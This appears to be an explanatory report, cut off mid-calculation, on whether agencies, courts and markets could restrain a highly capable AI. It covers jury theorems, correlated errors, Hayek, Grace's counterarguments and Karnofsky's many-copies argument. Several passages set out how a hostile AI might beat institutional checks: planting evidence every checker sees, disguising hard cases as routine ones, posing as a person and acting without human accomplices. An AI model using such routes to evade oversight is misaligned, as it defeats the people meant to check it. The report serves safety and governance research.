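# Can institutions that pool many human minds hold a single highly capable AI in check?

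## The comparison, and how agencies and markets pool many minds

Societies rely on institutions to hold dangerous people in check. An institution is a lasting arrangement, such as an agency, court, firm or market, through which many people act or decide under common rules. Tax authorities catch evaders who are cleverer than most of the inspectors, and police forces solve crimes that no single detective could have solved. They succeed partly through money, legal powers and force, and partly through the combined thinking of their members. An institution's pooled capacity is its ability to find out, decide and do things that none of its members could manage alone.

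Researchers in AI safety and political theory have begun to ask whether an institution's pooled capacity would still be enough if its adversary (the person, firm or AI system it is trying to hold in check) were a highly capable AI. Such an AI could run as many copies at once, each a separate running process of the same trained model. It could also work faster than people, and its copies together might do as much thinking as the institution's whole staff. Whether an AI would ever develop hostile aims is a large and separate debate, but one can assume such aims and ask whether the AI or the institution would out-think the other.

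### The argument and the premise in dispute

The hopeful answer reasons from human wrongdoers to artificial ones, and it is short enough to set out in full.

1. Institutions restrain individuals who mean harm, and they manage it partly because they out-think them.
2. A highly capable AI is one more individual.
3. So institutions can restrain a highly capable AI.

Premise 1 has considerable support. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a stronger claim than the premise requires. It argues that humans are powerful largely because they share small discoveries and accumulate them over time, and that any one person's intelligence contributes very little. On that account, we should not expect an entity somewhat cleverer than a person to match what a hundred thousand people achieve together, because that would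 take something on the scale of a society.

The same essay also gives a reason to doubt premise 2. Its best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans at both drawing on humanity's stored information and coordinating with one another. If so, the AI may well be on the scale of a society, and the comparison with a lone burglar or fraudster no longer holds.

So the dispute is over premise 2, and much of it depends on what "individual" means. An AI model is an individual in the sense that it has one name, one developer and one set of learned parameters. But the wrongdoers that institutions have long defeated were individuals in a narrower sense. They thought at human speed, could attend to one thing at a time, and had abilities within the range of the people pursuing them. An AI model might have none of these limits.

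Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume a rough parity of mind between governors and governed, and that this assumption has gone unexamined because it has always held. Rost calls this cognitive comparability. This report uses "cognitive parity" for the same rough equality between any checker and the party it checks. Legislatures can oversee central banks that know far more about money than they do. With the help of staff economists, legislators can tell whether inflation is on target, weigh the bank's testimony and replace its leaders. Rost describes this gap as bounded. A gap becomes radical when the overseers can no longer evaluate the other party well enough for the usual checks to work. The AI in Rost's analysis holds a public office and at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so the argument does not fully apply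 to an adversary, though a hostile system would presumably be harder to oversee.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gives a more everyday version in a newspaper article that Rinehart (2026) quotes with some scorn in *Human-by-Law*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg wrote, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. His remedy is to give everybody such a lawyer. The example is invented and proves nothing about real courts, but Zuckerberg assumes that one well-equipped litigant could get the better of an institution with judges, precedents and procedure.

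### Three ways of exceeding a human mind

How an AI might differ from just another individual depends on how it exceeds a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has a short entry on each. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Its *Collective superintelligence* describes a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Its *Quality superintelligence* defines the third kind, which is the hardest to pin down, as a system at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains this idea through the gap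 between humans and other animals; a dog, for example, could not follow a proof however much time it had.

Institutions have a modest collective advantage over individuals, but no advantage in speed or quality. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, applies this comparison to corporations. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which no person could do. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far stronger than this, but a corporation is a weaker version of the same kind of thing. It has no advantage in speed, because no number of programmers can write an operating system in one minute. It also has no advantage in quality. According to the article, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though nobody can test this.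 One reader of the article objected that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might reproduce the working of a greater mind and so gain quality or even speed. This is a conjecture, and today's corporations don't support it.

How much extra workers speed up a task depends on whether they can work on it at the same time. A parallel task can be split among many workers who do their parts simultaneously. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra workers do not shorten it. A hundred people could audit a hundred tax returns in a day if each return took one person a day, and so could a single mind that runs a hundred times as fast as a person. But if the task were a proof with a hundred serial steps, each a day's work for a person, the fast mind would still need one day, while the hundred people would need a hundred days because only one of them could work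 at a time.

*Superintelligence 5* concludes from this that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective on any task, because it can do the parts one after another without the need to communicate. The guide allows one possible exception, which is that a group may get further than a single person because its members bring different knowledge and approaches. It adds that this advantage is not unique to groups, since a single fast system could use different approaches at different times.

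The guide also points out that institutions move slowly compared with the people inside them. Suppose somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as any person could, but the company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put an alert employee near the door. Much of an institution's knowledge is thinking stored in advance like this. It is very effective against familiar offences, but the first response to a novel one comes from whoever happens to be on duty.

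### Voting and averaging

The simplest way to pool minds is to ask each the same question and count the answers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 why this can work. If three jurors judge independently and each has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that two particular jurors are right and the third is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so the chance that exactly two are right is three times that, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than one juror alone. *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) explains that we can multiply the probabilities because the jurors decide independently, and add them because only one of these outcomes can occur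 at a time.

For any odd number of voters N, each right with probability p, the same reasoning gives

P(majority right) = Σ [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where the sum runs over every number of correct votes k from m, the smallest majority, up to N. Put in 101 voters, a majority of 51 and p = 0.6, and the answer is about 98%. The reason is easy to see without the formula. On average 60.6 of the voters will be right, and the typical swing around that figure is about 5 votes. The majority fails only when 50 or fewer are right, which takes a swing of more than 10. A crowd of people who are each barely better than a coin has turned into a nearly reliable judge.

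The theorem depends on two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls competence and independence. Competence means that each voter is right more than half the time, and independence means that one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Without competence, a majority can do worse than a single voter chosen at random. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes a question with a correct answer and, in Condorcet's version, only two options. An agency faces such a question when it decides whether a transaction is fraudulent, but not when it has to devise a plan, because a vote can choose between plans only after somebody has produced them.

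Averaging extends the idea to quantities, such as inspectors' estimates of how much a firm has hidden. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of how groups come to outperform their members, lists averaging among the main mechanisms and gives the usual explanation that random errors tend to cancel. If each estimate has a typical error of σ and the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has a typical error of σ/√n. So if a hundred inspectors make independent errors of typically 10 million each, their average will typically be wrong by 1 million. Experiments with real groups mostly find a gain too, though larger groups don't always gain more.

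### When members make the same mistakes

Independence is the weak point, an assumption that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". It can fail even when members vote in secret and never confer because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who do not influence one another may still be influenced by the same things. Jurors hear the same witnesses, economists learn the same methods from the same textbooks, and everybody in a hot and noisy room thinks a little worse. Because of these common causes, members of a group tend to make mistakes together, and voting and averaging cannot remove these correlated errors.

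It is possible to say exactly how much this costs in the case of averaging. Suppose that n people make estimates, that each person's error has variance σ² and averages out to zero over many questions, and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. (At ρ = 0 the errors have nothing to do with each other; at ρ = 1 they are identical.) The variance of the group's average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

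A group of m fully independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as that of the real group:

effective number of minds = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.2 on a question of this sort, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8, so the effective number of people is 1,000 / 200.8, or just under 5. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never rise above 1/ρ, which here is exactly 5. The figure of 0.2 is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is not extreme, and the result is a reason not to compare an institution with an AI by counting people.

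By the same formula, a hundred people with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about 17 independent minds, more than three times as many as the thousand. An institution that wants better judgement should therefore look for people with different training and sources of evidence before it looks for more people.

Votes behave in a similar way, as a small example shows. Suppose that in four cases out of five the evidence is sound, and each of 101 voters then has a 70% chance of being right. In the fifth case the evidence is misleading, and each voter's chance drops to 20%. Over all cases a voter is right 60% of the time, the same as in Condorcet's calculation. But the majority is now almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding voters will not lift it above 80%, because they only make the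 majority more certain to follow the evidence, even when it is misleading. (The correlation between any two voters in this example is one sixth.) Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem that accounts for such dependence and conclude that large crowds "are fallible but better than small groups". This is much weaker than the near-certainty Condorcet promised, but it is still a reason to prefer the crowd.

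An adversary makes matters worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying as an example of tasks on which people are more often wrong than right. Such trials are bad luck for an ordinary jury, but a capable adversary can create them on purpose by planting the one piece of evidence that every member of the institution will see. In the example above, if a deceiver makes the evidence misleading in two cases out of five instead of one in five, the majority's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, and adding voters doesn't prevent the drop.

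Correlation can also run between whole checks, and not only between people. Rost observes that a central bank may explain its reasoning poorly and still have to answer to a legislative committee, while the government keeps the power to replace its leaders. These checks are independent, so a weakness in one leaves the rest standing. But each depends on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Take that ability away, as a radical gap in capacity would, and they all fail at once. An institution with three safeguards would then have, in effect, one. (The same arithmetic applies to an AI's copies, which share their training.)

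### Dividing the work

Correlated errors limit what a group gains when everyone answers the same question, but they matter much less when the members do different things. A thousand inspectors working on different accounts can examine a thousand times as many as one inspector could, even if they would all make the same mistake on the same account.

The simplest benefit of dividing labour is volume. In an example from AI Impacts, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Specialisation also lets a group do more kinds of work. A hospital performs many more kinds of procedure than any one doctor could learn, and people who have mastered a skill can teach it to others with a fraction of the effort it took to discover. A group can also divide a problem by role, with some members proposing solutions and others looking for faults, which keeps the group from wasting time on bad ideas.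 Division of labour may be the most useful form of pooling for restraining someone, because a fraud usually leaves traces in several places, and finding them takes one person who knows about shipping documents, another who knows about bank transfers and a third who knows about the suspect's neighbours.

But knowledge divided among many people still has to reach whoever makes the decision that needs it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this the central problem of economics. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued against central planning of the economy. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge is of what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of a house that will be for sale this month and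 gone the next. Such facts never exist in one place, and a central office can receive them only as statistics, which leave out small differences that matter to the decision.

Hayek's answer was prices, which he illustrated with the example of tin. Suppose that a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or that a source of supply is lost. The few people who know about it bid for tin, and the price rises. Every other user now has a reason to use less tin, and needs to know only the price, not why it rose. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, and the makers of those substitutes look for substitutes of their own. Soon tens of thousands of people have adjusted to an event that hardly any of them has heard about, without anyone giving an order. Hayek did not claim that the adjustment is perfect, and he noted that prices do this job less well as they become more rigid.

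In Hayek's account, the market's advantage over a single mind comes from information rather than reasoning power. He allowed that a single mind with all the information could "just conceptually" arrive at the same solution. But thinking faster does not tell an AI which steamers are half empty. To match a market, it would have to get such information by watching prices, as everybody else does, or by having a great many observers in different places.

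Inside an organisation, where there are usually no prices, hierarchy does some of what prices do in a market. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, asked how a firm should arrange its knowledge when it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. In his model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers, who learn the rarer and harder ones. Suppose that a tax office receives 1,000 queries, and that each level can settle nine in ten of those it receives. The front desk settles 900 and passes on 100. The second level settles 90 of these and passes the remaining 10 to the experts at the top. The office needs only a few people with rare and expensive knowledge, and they handle only the queries that the lower levels can't settle.

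One weakness of this arrangement is that a hard case reaches the experts only if someone at the front desk notices that it is hard. An ordinary taxpayer with a strange problem will say so, but an adversary will disguise a strange case as a routine one and then need to outwit only the least expert member of staff.

Written records pool minds across time. When inspectors retire, they leave behind case files, manuals and precedents, so a new recruit can start from what several generations of predecessors learned. AI Impacts illustrates the size of this effect by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks delivered from across the ocean, with very little of the intelligence that makes this possible being his own. A court or regulator has a somewhat similar advantage over a lone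 offender, but the comparison slightly overstates it because today's offenders have also been to school and can read most of the same books.

An AI can also share in records more easily than in any other form of pooling. According to the essay, an AI could plausibly get most of the relevant information by reading the internet. The exceptions include habits and customs, which people learn by copying, and the builders' knowledge embodied in a factory, which an owner can use without being able to write it down. Since the AI might acquire these in other ways, the essay treats them as a possible delay rather than a barrier.

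### What it costs to work together

All of this takes time and effort, and some accuracy is lost along the way. Coordination cost is what a group loses to communication, conflicting aims and mismatched work. One source is the number of pairs of people who might need to agree, which grows faster than the group itself. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each person can pair with n − 1 others and counting this way includes every pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The table compares this growth with the gains from voting and averaging, using odd group sizes so that no vote can end in a tie.

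| People in the group | Chance that the majority is right (each right 60% of the time, independently) | Effective number of minds when averaging, at ρ = 0.2 | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 2.1 | 3 |
| 11 | 75% | 3.7 | 55 |
| 101 | 98% | 4.8 | 5,050 |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 5.0 | 500,500 |

No real organisation lets everyone talk to everyone. If every ten people have a manager, and every ten managers have a manager above them, 1,000 front-line workers need 111 people above them. That makes 1,110 reporting lines instead of more than 600,000 possible pairs. But a message between two front-line workers in different branches may have to go up three levels and down three, passing through five managers who can each delay it, shorten it or get it wrong. An institution with many members therefore has to accept too many conversations, too long a chain, or some mixture of the two.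 Market prices need much less communication because nobody has to hold a conversation at all, but they achieve this by leaving out almost all the information a conversation could carry.

It is harder to say how much is lost in practice as groups grow. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter blamed the limits of attention, arguing that a field that doubles in size produces twice as many findings but can't absorb them, because researchers can read only so many papers. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One reader pointed out that both explanations fit a falling count. The commenter had also not published the figures, so the claim is weak evidence for any particular rate of loss. Attention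 is still a real constraint, for example when an agency has forty people to read ten thousand reports from the public.

Conflicting aims are the other large problem. The members of an institution have careers, rivalries and budgets to think about, and some of them may privately sympathise with the party they are supposed to restrain. The jury theorem and the formula for correlated errors both assume that everyone is trying to get the answer right, so neither accounts for this.

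### Agencies and markets

An agency has a mandate from a higher authority and can direct its staff. If the head of a regulator decides that a firm is dangerous, forty people can be working on it the next morning. A market has no mandate or staff. In Hayek's example, users of tin save it because it has become expensive, so nobody can instruct the tin market to keep tin from a particular buyer. Hayek thought it very significant that sellers and users do not need to know why demand has risen. This allows prices to coordinate people who have little information, but it also means that a market will supply an adversary who can pay as readily as it supplies anyone else.

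A market also cannot devise a plan. In a comment on AI Impacts' survey, one reader pointed out that market prices are not a way to choose among strategies. You could spend a hundred million dollars setting up a well-traded market and still have no way to make it design a nuclear reactor. The same reader noted that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake. Many traders had known about the mistake, sometimes for years, but it persisted because they had no authority to correct it and no way to profit from doing so.

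Agencies have the opposite trouble. They can act on what they know, but information has to come up through the hierarchy and arrives late and in summary. Courts and firms fall somewhere between. A court has a mandate and strong powers, but it generally waits for someone to bring a case. A firm directs its employees much as an agency does, towards ends its owners choose, and deals with everyone else through prices. It will restrain a wrongdoer when the wrongdoer costs it money or the law obliges it to.

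Premise 1 is therefore a claim about agencies, courts and, to some extent, firms. A market may well estimate the value of tin better than any trader in it, but it does not act to stop anyone. It becomes part of a system of restraint only when a body with a mandate uses its prices, hires people from it, or forbids sales on it.

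## The view that a society of minds outmatches any single one

The most reassuring view of AI holds that agencies and courts would keep the advantage of pooled minds even over an adversary much cleverer than any past wrongdoer, because a single mind achieves very little without a society behind it. Katja Grace gave the fullest version of this view in 2022, in the AI Impacts essay on the case for AI risk. She disputes the common assumption that an AI could overpower humanity once it surpasses an individual human. She still ends by calling existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it destroys humanity or takes permanent control of its future) "a reasonable concern".

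### Why a clever individual achieves so little

Grace's case begins with Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average modern American. Besides the knowledge he has inherited, Bob can coordinate with far more people through banks, instant messaging and the internet, while Alice might at best attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. An AI with human-level intelligence and no society to draw on would be in Alice's position. According to Grace, human-level intelligence on its own achieves almost nothing, perhaps a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

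Grace also doubts that intelligence brings great power among people who share the same inheritance. She argues that today's geniuses live much as their neighbours do, and cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than a person of average IQ. She uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike in ability for such comparisons to tell us much about AI. About 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst human players, while by rough guesses an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random, so the spread among humans is not small. But a 2,000-point gap in chess all but settles who wins, which is not reassuring if restraining an AI is more like a chess match than like earning a salary.

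Grace argues that each person trades their work for a small share of what society as a whole has produced. An AI twice as intelligent as any human would get a larger share, but the technology it could buy would be no better than anyone else's. To get better technology, it would have to invent some, in competition with everyone already working on the problem.

Grace's example of that competition is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, among them. To see roughly why, suppose that 100,000 equally productive people need three years and that the work divides perfectly among them. A recruit who does as much as a hundred of the others adds 0.1% to the workforce, so the project finishes about a day earlier. To do the whole job alone in three years, the recruit would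 have to be a thousand times more productive still. Grace allows that the project might have needed twice as much labour without certain people, though she suspects they were mostly managing rather than doing science.

The example exaggerates how much thinking the project took, since most of the hundred thousand people were building and running plants to produce uranium and plutonium. An AI could have matched the project's scientists with much less than a hundred thousand people's worth of thought, although it would still have needed the plants. This doesn't undermine Grace's general conclusion that society-level accomplishments take "a society-scale entity".

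Society also controls access to what it has accumulated. People can do more with it if they have a job, money, legal rights and others who listen to them. Humans might deny an AI most of these, and if its earnings go to its owners, it will not grow richer by working. This would severely limit an AI that follows the rules. A hostile one might steal money or pass itself off as a person, so how much it is limited depends on how well institutions can catch it.

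### The evidence from cultural evolution

Grace refers readers to a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which she admits she has not read, for the claim that humans owe their power to shared knowledge. *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015) attributes human success to "our collective brains", meaning the ability of groups to connect and learn from one another. Part of Henrich's evidence comes from lost European explorers. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, illustrates his work with Sir John Franklin, who died with 128 officers and crew after ice trapped them off King William Island in the Arctic. Inuit had long lived in the region. Franklin's men were presumably no less intelligent, but they had not grown up learning how to hunt and keep warm there.

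In a more recent review, *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) use statistical evidence to argue that innovation depends on how large, diverse and well connected a population is. More than one person independently came up with each of calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the ideas behind them were already circulating and that no particular genius was indispensable. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares the innovator's role to a neuron's, because our thoughts don't require any specific neuron either.

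American patent records fit this account. Between 1880 and 1940, counties with more people produced more innovations per person, and the effect was larger where surnames, a rough proxy for differences in background, were more varied. People with the same surname patented more when they lived in a more diverse county. Patenting per person doubled in the two decades after a railway reached a county. When the United States restricted immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe in 1924, patenting fell by two-thirds across the 36 fields in which Eastern Europeans had been contributing, and Henrich and Muthukrishna report a fall of 62% among native-born Americans. Railway companies and legislators did not make these choices at random, so none of these results is conclusive alone. But the studies also use events such as famines abroad, which sent immigrants to some counties for reasons that had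 little to do with how inventive those counties were.

Laboratory experiments compare the effects of talent and connection more directly. In one set, participants learned to tie rock-climbing knots or to copy a complicated picture with editing software, and then taught the next "generation" of participants. Some could learn from more teachers than others. Both groups included naturally gifted people, but by the final generation the worst performer in the group with more teachers did better than the best performer in the group with fewer.

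*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) describes an experiment in which humans and simple learning programs produced virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partially connected. Henrich and Muthukrishna explain that in a fully connected population, everyone may adopt the first decent solution and stop developing alternatives that would eventually have been better. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but after the Model T appeared in 1908 they largely vanished from American roads for a century. An agency that trains everyone in one method and circulates every finding at once may likewise settle too early on one way of handling an unfamiliar adversary.

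This evidence gives the hopeful view some support, because it shows that differences between human networks can outweigh differences between human brains. However, none of the participants had abilities far outside the human range, and Derex and Boyd found that reasoning ability played an important role in producing innovations. Inventing things also differs from restraining an adversary. A county can accumulate patents over twenty years, whereas an agency may have a few weeks to work out what an adversary is planning.

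### Diverse groups and better judges

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a similar claim about decisions. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that the collective intelligence of citizens, which she calls democratic reason, depends more on their cognitive diversity than on their individual ability. Cognitive diversity is difference in how people see, interpret and try to solve a problem. Moore (2016), in *A review of Landemore's Democratic Reason*, restates her view that a diverse group will make better decisions than a less diverse one even if the less diverse group's members are individually smarter. *Democratic Reason*, the Living Library's description of her book, applies this to both deliberation and majority rule, and ranks inclusiveness above individual competence in deliberation.

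Clever people with the same training tend to get stuck in the same place, and a less able person who approaches the problem differently may see a way past it. We can use the formula for correlated errors to check whether this advantage can outweigh a difference in ability. Suppose that twelve experts estimate how much money a firm has hidden, with a typical error of 8 million each and a correlation of 0.6 between any two. The variance of their average is 64 × (1 + 11 × 0.6) / 12, or about 40.5, so their typical error as a group is about 6.4 million. A hundred less able but more varied people might have a typical error of 12 million each and a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average is 144 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) / 100, or about 15.7, so their typical error as a group is about 4 million, well below that of the experts.

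These figures, though invented, also show where diversity stops helping. However many such people join the second group, the variance of their average stays above 144 × 0.1, or 14.4, which means a typical error of about 3.8 million. A single judge with a typical error of 3 million would be more accurate than the group at any size. A diverse institution therefore has good prospects against an AI that estimates slightly better than the experts, but it could still lose to one that estimates much better, unless it managed to reduce the correlation between its members' errors further.

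Much of the support for the general claim that diversity beats ability comes from computer simulations, which are very different from a working legislature. Landemore is defending participation by all citizens, whereas the bodies that pursue wrongdoers mostly recruit people with similar qualifications. Her argument therefore doesn't show that these bodies already have the advantage.

### Intelligence as something social

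Some recent work questions whether it makes sense to set "an AI" against "society" at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to markets, bureaucracies and print, all of which let people use information that others have gathered, usually in a compressed form that loses detail. People who ask a chatbot to help with a job application are, in effect, consulting thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. *AI as Social Technology* traces this idea to Herbert Simon, who held that people build large institutions because each person can process so little information alone. Together, markets, bureaucracies and democracies make humanity into what the economic historian Brad DeLong calls an "anthology intelligence".

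A model could rival the society that wrote its training text even if its abilities come from that society. On Grace's account, Bob's abilities are also borrowed, and he is no less powerful for that. Farrell and colleagues' claim that large models are not agents with aims of their own is more reassuring than the source of the models' abilities. But they made that claim about the models of early 2025, and accepted that an artificial system could in principle acquire the relevant capacities.

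A year later one of them, James Evans, co-wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which discusses AI agents that copy themselves. The three reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the role those accounts played in the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with a much larger number of AI agents.

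This supports the premise that societies out-think individuals, but it also makes the lone AI that the hopeful argument depends on unlikely. An agent with a hard task can create copies of itself, give them different parts and combine the results. Even one model may contain something like a society. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generate debates between different perspectives as they work. From experiments that strengthened this pattern, they conclude that it is one cause of the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. They also don't expect human institutions to cope unaided. They write, "Power must check power", and want governments to have their own AI systems.

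### Corporations and governments

Grace also makes an argument that does not depend on AI being a lone individual. Corporations can already do more than any single human. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that people would want, and the goals they have partly conflict with everybody else's. They also seek power. Grace reasons that if these features were enough to make an AI take over the world, corporations should have done so by now. Instead, they cause problems that people and organised groups can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

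The argument is a good test of whether the case for AI risk is incomplete. Corporations might be harmless because they consist of humans, who can rein them in, or because they are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace accepts that any of these could explain the difference between corporations and AI. But then anyone making the case for AI risk has to state that explanation and show that AI lacks the same limitation.

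Several people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, have listed ways that AIs differ from states and corporations. A reply to *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a forum post that treats companies and states as superhuman entities, lists three. First, states and corporations need humans and so have no reason to get rid of them. Second, they are full of competing factions that often fail to coordinate. Third, other states and corporations hold them in a balance of power, which might not constrain AIs that exceeded all of humanity combined. The first two differences matter a good deal here because a company that plans a serious crime usually has to tell some of its employees, any of whom may go to the police, whereas an AI might not need human accomplices.

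The parallel is also weak because governments that restrain corporations are often larger than the corporations, and have courts, police and thousands of officials. The record therefore shows that a large organisation can restrain a smaller one of the same general kind, but not that an institution can restrain something with as much combined capacity as itself.

Another reply to Grace is that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and we should expect the greatest dangers to come from the most powerful organisations. If people on another planet had never formed a group larger than a family and asked us whether large organisations are safe, it would be a mistake to tell them about our experience with companies but not with states.

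Experience with governments is much less comforting. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on millions of people. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The reply concludes only that the record of governments might support either side. It also suggests that corporations may have behaved better partly because governments would never let them keep a nuclear arsenal. If so, the good record of corporations is evidence that a stronger body can restrain a weaker one, and the record of governments is the better guide to what happens when no stronger body exists.

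### What Grace concedes

Grace's essay contains several of the best objections to the hopeful view. One is that adding more people won't solve some problems. Suppose we could grade mathematical problems by difficulty, and several humans can solve problems at level 9 but none can solve one at level 10. Then human society can't solve a level 10 problem either. The first AI to do so would be only slightly better than the best human, but it would surpass all of society in this respect.

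Pooling many minds helps most when a problem can be split up. The history of multiple invention suggests that people have often reached results beyond any individual by solving one part and leaving the rest to others. But an adversary can choose a problem that is hard to split. It could look for a single flaw in a bank's software that no human expert would find, and a thousand experts would be of little help to the bank because they would all miss it.

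Another difficulty is that restraining an adversary is a competitive task. Grace points out that some tasks leave AI little room to improve on humans, either because humans already do them nearly perfectly or because, as with long-range weather forecasts, better performance soon becomes intractable. But she lists competitive tasks among those with plenty of room, since success in them depends on being better than one's opponent. She imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally good defence attorneys, which leaves the outcome little changed, but this balance requires both sides to have the AI.

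The concession that AI systems probably share knowledge and coordinate better than people do is more damaging, because her account of human power rests on those two advantages. Tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and contact with experts rather than from manuals, might at least slow an AI down. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research which found that countries can't break into an industry unless they already have related ones, and which attributes this to tacit knowledge.

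There is also some evidence against assuming that AIs coordinate well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how many AI agents of roughly human generality might together form a superintelligence, much as people do in organisations. *Superminds Test* (2026) looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. The agents did no better than individual frontier models at complex reasoning, rarely combined information spread among them, and often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts received no reply. The result is evidence against the idea that large numbers are enough, but nobody had organised these agents to pursue a common goal, so it doesn't reveal much about what organised agents could do.

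Grace concedes that the result probably depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. Systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. In an interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she says the "giant risk" is that "huge piles of cognitive labor" will go to new minds. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that her objections either have answers already or do not apply to a slightly different version of the argument for risk. An obvious revision is to assume that developers keep building more systems, and more capable ones, rather than to consider one AI somewhat more capable than a person. On that assumption, the Manhattan Project example shows only how far developers would have to go.

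Grace answers that the speed of this growth matters. If AI did only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking for a long time, and spent little of that on its own schemes, people would learn how to contain it before it did most of the thinking. She describes this taking several decades, but only as a possibility. She regards the amount of new cognitive labour as an empirical question that the usual argument for AI risk does not address.

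## The view that an AI run in many copies is itself a collective

Grace takes comfort in the possibility that AI will do only a small share of the world's thinking for a long time. In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the share could become large very quickly. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, points out that whoever trains one human-level system can run many copies of it. On this view, premise 2 of the hopeful argument is false. The adversary would be a population, and it could threaten civilisation even if no member were cleverer than a person.

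### Hundreds of millions of copies

A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which was expensive for Microsoft to develop but costs each user very little to run. When training ends, the developer still has the machines it used and can run copies on them.

To estimate how many copies those machines could run, Karnofsky used figures from Biological Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts how much computing power a transformative AI would need. He assumed that a system able to do any job a person can do remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036, which was on the early side of the report's range. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. Karnofsky supposed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing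 used for training could therefore run a copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

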